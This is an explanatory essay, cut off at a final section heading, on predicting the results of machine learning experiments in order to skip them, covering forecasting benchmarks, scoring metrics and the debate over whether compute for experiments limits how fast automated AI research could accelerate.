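# Predicting the results of AI experiments in order to skip them

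## Why AI research waits on experiments, and what skipping one means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a model, learns a task from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Building a model involves many choices, such as what data to train it on, how to arrange its parts, and how large a correction to make after each mistake. Researchers can settle few of these from theory, so they mostly find out what works by training a model and measuring it. This takes minutes for a small model and months for the largest, and researchers often need one result before they can sensibly choose the next experiment.

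A researcher who could predict an experiment's result would not have to wait for it. This matters more now that AI systems do research themselves. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* that research agents (AI systems that propose, program and evaluate experiments on their own) can propose experiments faster than they can run them. If running experiments is the slow step, the speed of automated research depends partly on how many runs a good forecaster could replace.

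### What an experiment is

An experiment starts from a baseline, a working model with a known score. The researcher makes a change, carries out a training run (fitting the model to data once, from start to planned end), scores the new model on the same test and compares the two scores. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Its baseline, a simple text classifier, had a log loss of 0.432. Log loss penalizes a model for giving low probability to the right answer, so lower is better. Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, proposed training a second classifier and averaging its predictions with those of the first. The loss fell to 0.361, so the result of the experiment was an improvement of 0.071.

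Experiments on language models follow the same pattern but take longer. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The team's standard test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, or word fragments, which took about a day and a half on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The team ran over 100 tests during the project. Adding scientific papers to the training text can make small models worse, even though the papers look like excellent material, so the team had reason not to trust intuition.

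Two of the team's working rules explain why experiments have to wait for one another. The first was to change one thing at a time, so that the team could tell which change caused an improvement. The second was to adopt any change that helped into a new baseline, and to test the next change against that. Together they create serial dependencies, meaning that a researcher cannot choose or begin one step until an earlier result arrives. Suppose a team wants to try a new optimizer, the rule that adjusts the parameters, and then find the best step size for it. The second experiment makes sense only if the new optimizer does better than the old one in the first.

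Preparing for every outcome while waiting soon becomes impractical, because each unknown yes-or-no result doubles the number of branches, and ten in a row produce 1,024. When a result suggests an idea nobody had thought of, the team could not have listed the branches in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because improvements need several rounds of testing. Epoch AI allows one exception, which is a simulator of the production line accurate enough for the engineers to test in parallel. An accurate forecaster of machine learning results would be a simulator of this kind.

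### Computing cost and waiting time

Researchers measure the computing an experiment uses in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. Hugging Face's standard test ran on eight chips for 36 hours, so it used about 288. Tests and debugging for SmolLM3 used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. At some companies, final training runs take a much smaller share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. Experiments account for much of the remainder, which also includes generating synthetic data and training models that are never released.

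Wall-clock time is elapsed time. With 800 chips, a hundred independent tests of 36 hours each can all finish in 36 hours. If each test depends on the one before, the hundred tests use the same number of GPU-hours but take 150 days, and most of the chips sit idle.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) builds this distinction into a benchmark of research taste, defined as skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark covers the last two. The model under test designs experiments, a separate AI system programs them, and they run one at a time on a single H100 for at most 40 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this serial budget cannot be traded for a parallel one, because extra hours let a researcher learn from one result and try again, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round.

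More chips can shorten a single training run, within limits. The main method is to process more examples at each step so that the run needs fewer steps. *Power Lines* (2025), a study of how training settings should change with scale, shows that beyond a certain point this takes more computation in total, and that the extra computation saves less and less time. Meanwhile, Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, though it also gave economic reasons for developers not to train for much longer than nine months.

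### Ranking, stopping and skipping

A forecast can save time or money in three ways, which need different levels of accuracy.

Ranking requires the least accurate forecasts. The researcher has more candidate experiments than the budget allows and uses forecasts to decide which to run first. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a language model choose 3 experiments out of every 16. The chosen three still run in full, so their real scores expose any mistake about them before anyone builds on it. A forecaster that does only somewhat better than chance is therefore useful, and Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that any non-trivial accuracy could be valuable for this purpose. Ranking raises the average quality of the experiments the researcher runs, but it does not shorten the wait for any single result.

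Early termination, stopping a run before its planned end because it looks unpromising, shortens the wait but requires more of the forecaster, who has to be dependable about each particular run. Some runs start badly and finish well, and if the researcher stops one of those, nobody sees the good result. A forecaster who is right only slightly more often than chance would stop nearly half of the good runs. Early termination is feasible because the forecaster can use the learning curve so far (the plot of performance over the course of training). When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0, another Anthropic model, keep thinking while experiments ran, it moved toward this practice unprompted, commonly writing down numerical predictions beforehand and listing the conditions under which it would stop a run.

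Skipping an experiment means acting on a predicted result without running the experiment. This saves the whole wait, but the forecaster gets no data and no later correction, and subsequent work relies on the prediction. If ten successive decisions each rest on a skipped experiment, and each forecast independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So 90% accuracy is poor for a long chain of skips, though it would be excellent for ranking experiments. With 99% accuracy, the chance that all ten are right rises to about 90%.

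Some systems already skip experiments. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 500,000 logged programs to predict what a machine learning program would print if run, including error messages and the final score. Their research agent ran a program when the predictor's confidence fell below a threshold. It also ran any program predicted to set a new best score, because the final submission had to rest on a measured result. Otherwise, it used the predicted output to revise its work. This cut the time spent running programs by 30 to 40%, and solution quality broadly held up. The conditions were favorable, since all 17 tasks had also appeared in the training data.

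### The forms of a prediction and how to score them

The simplest prediction is whether a change will help or hurt. The natural score is the percentage of correct predictions, but this can make a forecaster look better than they are. If four in five changes make a model worse, someone who always answers "worse" is right 80% of the time, but their answers don't help anyone choose between changes.

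Predictions of order avoid that trap. Pairwise accuracy is how often a forecaster picks the better of two options, and guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues used pairs of research ideas from published papers and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They put each question to the model twice, with the ideas swapped, and marked inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that always favors the first idea on the page scores zero. For longer lists, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. With no ties, it equals

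1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the gap between an item's predicted and actual rank. If a forecaster ranks four changes A, B, C, D and the true order is B, A, C, D, two items are each one place out. Then Σd² = 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A prediction of size estimates the change as a number. Bansal and colleagues score such predictions mainly by R², the share of variation in the actual results that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for. They interpret R² using a simple model in which outcomes follow a bell curve. In that model, a forecaster's top-ranked idea yields on average √R² of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. An R² of 0.49 therefore corresponds to 70% of the available gain.

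R² does not measure whether predictions are the right size. A forecaster who predicts exactly half of every true change still gets a perfect R² of 1. This error does not affect rankings, but it can lead a researcher to skip an experiment wrongly, because the decision may depend on whether a gain is large enough to justify a slower or more expensive model. Bansal and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the fitted line, and Wang and colleagues report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and measured gains.

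A single number still leaves out how sure the forecaster is. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tells its forecasting model to predict the median outcome of one run, the value that the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and not an average over repeated runs. The most informative forecast is a full probability distribution, which gives a probability to every possible result. In practice, researchers often reduce this to the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as "this change will beat the baseline", and evaluate it with the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

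Suppose two forecasters estimate the probability that each of three proposed changes will beat the baseline, and only the first change does. The cautious forecaster gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average to a Brier score of about 0.14. The bolder forecaster gives 1, 1 and 0, for squared errors of 0, 1 and 0 and a Brier score of about 0.33. Both get the direction right two times out of three, but the bolder one scores worse than someone who says 50% each time. A researcher who wants to skip experiments has to decide case by case whether to trust a forecast, which works only if the forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right, a property known as calibration.

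### How much time skipping could save

Suppose that research consists entirely of waiting for experiments, and that a forecaster lets the researcher skip a fraction f of the waiting time without ever being wrong. A project that took time T now takes (1 − f)T, so research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − f).

Skipping half the waiting (f = 0.5) doubles the speed of research. At f = 0.9 research goes 10 times as fast, and at f = 0.99, 100 times. Most of the gain comes close to f = 1, where the speed depends almost entirely on the last few experiments that are hard to predict. The 30 to 40% that Ko and colleagues saved would make research 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast.

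Here, f is a share of time, not of experiments. If nine tests take a day each and a tenth takes 21 days, skipping the nine short ones removes 9 days out of 30, so f is only 0.3. Skipping a test that runs alongside a longer one doesn't shorten the total time.

The formula leaves out the time lost to wrong predictions, which can send a project down a bad path for longer than the skipped run would have taken. It also leaves out time spent on work other than waiting, such as thinking, programming and reading results. If waiting makes up a share w of the total time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − wf). With w = 0.5, even predicting every result perfectly would only double the pace.

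That second omission is serious for human researchers, but it matters less as AI systems take over the thinking and programming and do them faster, because w then moves toward 1. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who considered a company where 30 digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times the mental labor. The researchers guessed, with great uncertainty, that progress would go 2 to 20 times faster, and most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Five people are a small sample, and the interviews date from March 2024, but the reasoning does not depend on their exact figures. Once thinking is fast and plentiful, the pace of research depends mostly on how many experiments researchers still have to wait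 for. The next question is how large f can be for a researcher far better than any human.

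## The view that better thinking can replace most experiments

Several writers who expect AI systems to surpass human researchers also expect those systems to wait for far fewer results, bringing f close to 1. Their arguments mix three claims: that a better thinker would learn more from each experiment, would need fewer experiments to make the same progress, or would need none at all. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. A researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment may want to run more of them, since each is more valuable. A researcher who needs only a tenth as many experiments still has to wait for their results.

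### Learning more from each observation

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, made the best-known argument that people learn too little from what they see. His essay *That Alien Message* (2008) tells a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and people read the changes as a binary message. They receive 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. The changes then stop for ten years.

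The scientists keep studying the one grid. To test ideas without new data, they show talented students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Two main theories remain: that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules. When a second grid starts to arrive, its first 128 bits, about two minutes of signal, favor the five-dimensional theory. The third grid requires a major revision, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected.

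Behind the story is a claim about Bayesian reasoning, the method of revising probabilities as evidence arrives. An ideal reasoner starts with many hypotheses and gives each a probability, with simpler ones getting more. Each observation then takes probability away from the hypotheses that predicted something else. Suppose that every hypothesis makes a firm prediction about the next bit, and that those predicting a 1 hold a share p of the total probability. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates the share 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates the share p. The share that the reasoner should expect to eliminate is therefore

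p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is never more than one half. This is the theoretical limit Yudkowsky cites, and it is a generous one. Twenty bits that each remove half of the remaining probability can narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to one, and a short video holds many millions of bits. Bits that repeat earlier ones add nothing, and neither do bits unrelated to the question.

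Yudkowsky argues that people learn far less from data than they could. He writes that Einstein did not come "within a million light-years of making efficient use of sensory ...". He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as one possible explanation by the third frame. In machine learning, for example, a researcher who notes only whether a change helped learns at most one bit from a training run that may have logged thousands of loss values.

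The limit, however, measures only the information available, not the work of extracting it. Reaching it would mean checking every hypothesis a computer could express, which takes infinite computing power, and Yudkowsky himself would bet that no mind will ever come close. A mind could also consider the right hypothesis without knowing that it is true. Yudkowsky allows that Newton's theory might still look more likely than Einstein's after three frames. In his story, a brilliant civilization still had two theories after ten years of work, and used two minutes of new signal to decide between them. The argument gives good reason to think that a mind could need very little new data, but not that it could do without any.

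In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky addressed the objection that fast thinking doesn't help a mind with slow instruments. He asked readers to imagine a civilization locked in a box, drawing every inference it could from the data it already had while looking for faster ways to get more. He conceded that it might still spend time waiting for its instruments, but doubted that the total wait would seem long to anyone outside.

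He also suggested checking whether a field's labs close at night to tell whether its progress is limited by thinking or by equipment. Most labs do close, so he concluded that the researchers' thinking sets the pace there. Observatories and particle accelerators run every minute they can, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time.

By this test, AI companies resemble observatories. *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's supplement to their scenario *AI 2027*, describes a typical company whose chips run one team's experiments while another team writes code. Medium-sized runs often continue overnight with nobody watching. But busy equipment may still be badly used. Yudkowsky thought smarter physicists might ask better questions or get more out of data they already had, and the case for running fewer AI experiments depends on the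 same possibility.

### Needing fewer experiments

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the general principle that "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results". Most of the methods they list still require test results but get them sooner. A clever reasoner could find a faster test that is just as reliable, run many rough tests in parallel, combine several tests and separate the results afterward, or build equipment that works faster.

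Researchers can avoid a test in two other ways. One is to find the answer in existing data. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that general relativity correctly accounted for Mercury's known motion, which Newton's theory got wrong, so careful physicists had good reason to accept it before the eclipse observations of 1919. The other is to build something that works whatever the test would have shown. Engineers did this with GPS satellites, giving them one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and another that did not.

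Both methods have limits in AI research. Mercury's orbit could settle the matter because astronomers had already measured it precisely, but a new training method may have no such record. Preparing for both outcomes is often practical for one test, but not for a long series.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to AI research in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagined 100 million automated researchers at one company and named limited computing power for experiments as their most important obstacle. He expected them to use that computing power at least 10 times as effectively as people do, so a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only about 10 times as fast.

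Part of that gain would come from more careful work. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with Aschenbrenner that most projects could use 3 to 10 times less computing by avoiding trivial bugs, getting things right the first time and running only the most informative experiments. The rest would come from better intuition about how experiments will turn out. An intern at a leading company told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because the results were already predictable. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to develop much stronger intuition by training on the outcomes of millions of experiments. They might also learn to judge a large run from its first 1%.

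The intern's story shows that experienced researchers already skip experiments, but not that they are right to do so. If nobody ran the rejected experiments, nobody found out how often the senior researcher was wrong. The estimate of 3 to 10 is also informal, and it includes savings from fixing bugs, which doesn't require predicting results.

Tom Davidson of Forethought gives a similar list in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With abundant thinking, he argues, a company could:

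- run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them;
- design each experiment much better;
- stop experiments early wherever possible;
- come up with much better ideas to test; and
- make every part of its software more efficient.

Davidson was answering an economic model in which a fixed supply of computing caps the pace of progress no matter how many researchers there are. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers using today's chips would speed up software progress less than 10-fold. His case is mainly about experiments that use less computing and are more informative. Nothing on his list requires a company to run fewer experiments overall, and he expects the number to rise, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let a company run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

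Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gains from such a list, measured by how many times faster AI software improves with AI researchers than with humans alone. They considered AI systems that match the best human programmers but work faster and in greater numbers. They estimated a speed-up of 1.2 to 2 times from running smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 from wasting less computing, such as by catching bugs and stopping runs early, and 1.1 to 1.5 from testing more variables at once. After adding a gain from concentrating chips on the most urgent project, and a possible loss because identical systems share blind spots, they settled on an overall speed-up of 5 times.

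Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same method to AI systems as good as the best human researchers at every part of the job. Multiplying the individual gains gave a 417-fold speed-up, which they thought was too high, so they adopted 25-fold instead, based on surveys of researchers. In one of those surveys, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated speed-ups for separate improvements that multiplied to about 14, but when asked directly about the overall speed-up, they guessed about 5. Each estimate can be plausible even when their product is not, partly because the savings overlap. For example, a researcher who has already chosen a good experiment has less to gain from stopping it early.

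For researchers beyond the human range, the forecast depends on research taste, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as roughly how fast someone learns from experiments. They asked eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which the choice of experiments accounted for 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined an AI system twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median. Since 3.25² is about 10, they gave it a speed-up of 250. They also speculate that human-like researchers of this caliber could make the same progress with a tenth of the experimental resources, and that the advantage from choosing experiments could eventually reach 1,000-fold or more.

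If waiting time fell in proportion to resources, a tenfold saving would correspond to f = 0.9 and a thousandfold saving to f = 0.999. There is very little evidence for the thousandfold figure. Eight acquaintances of the forecasters compared people within existing companies, and the rest is extrapolation, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call highly speculative. In a note added in December 2025, they say the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

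A commenter in an online discussion of Davidson's post gave a better reason to expect gains above the human level. The commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think 10 times more slowly, the best of whom only matches OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps by a factor of 10. It would be a strange coincidence if better thinking stopped speeding up progress at exactly the level of human researchers.

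Davidson replied that the alien company might have more computing power than it could use, whereas real researchers already ask for more, so the benefits of better thinking could stop growing not far above the present level. He still considered the example a strong argument. He also raised a limit the example doesn't address: some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which may hold back progress even when chips are plentiful. He expects this to matter somewhat but doubts it would prevent a large speed-up.

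### Needing no experiments

None of these writers claims that AI research could do without experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even a civilization of extremely intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for results, and Aschenbrenner's automated researchers still don't have enough computing power. Davidson comes closest, with a thought experiment he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Because training a neural network consists of arithmetic, a company with an unlimited number of thinkers could have them do all the calculations in their heads and get the result of an experiment without running it on a computer.

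Davidson says only that this is obviously infeasible, but a rough calculation shows why. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Hugging Face's standard test, which trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, takes about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A billion people each doing one operation per second without rest would need more than 8,000 years. AI thinkers would not help, because they also run on chips. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs around 200 billion operations to write one token, so using it to multiply two numbers takes billions of times more computing than multiplying them directly.

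The thought experiment does show that a model of research is wrong in the extreme case if it implies that no amount of thinking can make up for a shortage of computing. Davidson concludes that researchers should take seriously the possibility that such a shortage limits progress very weakly, or not at all, in less extreme cases too.

In Greenblatt's thought experiment, the thinkers would have to carry out every step of the training run in order, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. They would be running the whole experiment in their heads instead of on chips, so the thought experiment does not show that anyone could foresee a result. To save time, a forecaster needs a shortcut that reaches the answer with far less calculation than the run itself, and the thought experiment gives no reason to think that such shortcuts exist.

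## The view that results must be found by running the experiment

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected the idea that solving a problem only requires thinking about it smartly enough. He called this idea "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

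Yudkowsky's story of the alien message partly supports Kelly, because the scientists in it needed new data to choose between their last two theories. Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree about how often existing data contain the answer.

Kelly also argues that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulating the cell doesn't remove the delay, because someone has to check the simulation against real cells, which still grow at their usual pace. Kelly accepts that advanced AI would speed up science, but not that discoveries would follow within hours or days of its arrival.

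### How far the biological examples apply to computers

A published reply, *Think Twice* (2013), separates how much data a thinker needs from how quickly the thinker can get more. On the amount of data, it gives cases where people had what they needed but missed the conclusion. Ancient civilizations had the materials for hot-air balloons, for example, but the first known flight was in 1783. It also cites a study in which half the respondents recognized Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. On speed, its suggestions largely match those of Yudkowsky and Soares, such as running many tests in parallel. One laboratory machine already tests 1,536 compounds at once.

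The Napoleon example is weaker than it looks because the respondents already knew his face, so the 168 bits only had to distinguish it from other faces they remembered. Experience can reduce the amount of new data a person needs, but the person has to acquire that experience first. *Think Twice* also concedes that verifying models will still require physical experiments, so the dispute is over how many experiments a superintelligence would need and how long they would take.

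Kelly's examples apply only partly to machine learning. A biologist doesn't know all the facts that determine how a cell ages, but a researcher about to train a model already has the program and the data. The training run is a long calculation from them, and faster chips can finish it sooner. The researcher also doesn't have to check the result against a slower process in nature, because the trained model is itself the object of study.

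Kelly's point about simulations also applies when a small training run stands in for a large one, because researchers can be sure that the small run is a good model of the large one only by carrying out the large run. His point about slow physical processes still applies where AI has to work in the physical world. One researcher in Forethought's interviews said that a lack of real-world data severely limits robotics, and that AI for protein folding and fusion reactors needs such data to confirm progress.

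### Methods that work only at large scale

Skeptics argue that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to know what works. They accept that careful planning can save some computing, but think the savings eventually run out. They add that researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more experiments.

A method's value may depend on scale, which is one reason to doubt that thought can replace large experiments. A researcher interviewed by Forethought gave the example of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to detect them. These can fail in small experiments and succeed in large ones. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers might not improve OpenAI's early language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2, though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A team that tested the method only on the early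 models could wrongly abandon it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends this to progress across the field. Improvements that depend on scale can look modest in small experiments, so researchers may struggle to identify the important ones before using a lot of compute. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, similarly reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

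*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Over five years, the reductions compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. Someone who judged the new methods only by small experiments would miss most of their value.

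The five researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much time better planning could save. Two thought better-designed experiments would speed up the experimental part of a project by only 10 to 15%, while two others estimated gains of at least 2-fold and up to 4- or 5-fold. Estimates of the gain from using smaller experiments wherever possible ranged from 5% to 10-fold. One researcher argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone could improve. The same researcher thought past experiments give limited guidance about future ones, which would be a serious problem for a forecaster trained on past experiments.

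*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a larger interview study, also found disagreement. Among the 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than staff at leading AI companies. Company staff see more large experiments, but they may also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

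Nathan Lambert, who worked on the language model Tülu 3, makes a different argument in *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He says research would speed up as much as some forecasts suggest only if computing efficiency and programming were its only bottlenecks. In practice, he writes, researchers poke around in data, build up intuitions and launch "yolo runs", ambitious training runs based largely on a hunch. The Tülu 3 team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert says the team found this by luck and could not have reached it by steadily improving a score.

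One team didn't foresee the Tülu 3 result, but a better forecaster might have. Yolo runs also count partly against Lambert's conclusion, since a researcher who launches one is trusting a prediction instead of running smaller tests first. A commenter replied to Lambert that the forecasts he criticizes assume AI systems that outperform people at all of research, including its messy parts. But even those systems might have to run the experiment to find an effect like the one in Tülu 3.

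### The economists' version

Economists express the skeptics' claim with a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is the computing available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking. All three equal 1 today. α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the pace depends on computing today, when 1% more computing would raise the pace by about α%. ρ (rho) measures how easily computing and thinking can replace each other.

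Suppose computing stays at 1 while thinking grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, leaving

Y = α^(1/ρ).

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the limit is 0.5⁻⁵, or 32. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could not raise the pace of progress above 32 times today's. With ρ = −0.4, the limit is about 6. The table shows how the pace approaches these limits.

| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
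|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

ρ describes how much experimental computing thought could replace. In this formula, halving the computing also halves the maximum pace, so at ρ = −0.4, unlimited thinkers could keep up today's pace with about 18% of today's experimental computing, but not with less. At ρ = −0.2, they would need about 3%. At ρ = 0, enough extra thought can make up for any cut in computing short of a complete one. The formula doesn't distinguish between ways of saving computing, so a low requirement could come from predicting results or from designing experiments that need less computing. It also leaves out the time spent waiting for one result before starting the next experiment.

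No one has a reliable value of ρ for AI research, so researchers at Epoch AI borrowed one from American manufacturing. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Epoch AI used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for σ, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of AI and labor markets, gives their range as 0.5 to 0.7 and notes that it describes ordinary capital, not AI. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the maximum speed-up is only 2.

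### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives several reasons not to apply such figures to AI research. One is that the estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while automated research could multiply the amount of thinking by many thousands. In the formula with α = 0.5, doubling the thinking raises the pace to 1.41 times its original level if ρ is 0 and to 1.38 times if ρ is −0.4. That difference would be hard to detect in a factory, but as thinking keeps increasing, the pace grows without limit if ρ is 0 and never exceeds about 6 times its original level if ρ is −0.4.

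The manufacturing estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A washing machine factory has no obvious equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Most estimates cover effects within about a year, before firms have reorganized around their new workforce. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, and Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganize research in days or weeks.

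Davidson also considers the objection that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Over the past decade, the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer such experiments. He argues that progress in algorithms should have slowed if these experiments were the main constraint. This is a good reply to a strict version of the objection, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests another explanation. If many improvements help only at large scale, the growth of the largest runs may have produced much of the measured progress.

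Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which makes the maximum speed-up at least 32 when α is 0.5. He gives good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but he bases his own range largely on his judgment and conversations with AI researchers about what is plausible.

A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out a problem for both sides. The formula treats computing and thinking alike, so it also limits how much extra computing can speed up research. If today's AI companies had only one person with an abacus to do all their calculations, someone there could set both inputs to 1, choose a ρ of −0.4 and conclude that modern chips would make research only a few times faster, which is absurd. The mistake is assuming that the two inputs start out in balance.

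α represents that assumption, and it matters as much as ρ. With ρ fixed at −0.4, the limit is 316 if α is 0.1, but only 1.3 if α is 0.9. One way to estimate α is from spending, because a company that buys its inputs efficiently should spend on each in proportion to its contribution. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that computing accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If α is two-thirds, the limits fall from 32 to about 7 at ρ = −0.2, and from 6 to under 3 at ρ = −0.4.

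### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figures with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing for their research, and estimated σ from how much the ratio of computing to staff rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

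The first model, which counts units of computing, gave a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. At that value, thinking could easily replace computing, and progress would have no upper limit. The second model counts the experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the largest training runs. It gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

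The models give different results because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose that wages and staff numbers stay the same, computing becomes 10 times cheaper, and the largest training run grows 100-fold, so it costs 10 times as much as the largest run did before. If a company doubles its spending on computing, it gets 20 times as many units but can afford only a fifth as many large experiments. Measured in units, the company bought much more of something that became cheaper, which gives a σ of 1.3 and suggests that computing and staff are substitutes. If we count large experiments instead, its purchases fell by less than the price rose, which gives a σ of 0.7 and suggests complements. Choosing between these calculations requires knowing whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, and the spending data don't settle that.

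The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, but the second model depends on variation in that number. They acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The assumption also conflicts with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing that year. A wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

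The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in all their checks.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with other economists, and it calls their earlier findings inconclusive. The paper proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, it suggests using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The survey would be cheapest, but it would again rely on people's guesses about research nobody had carried out.

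## The view that prediction chooses experiments but does not replace them

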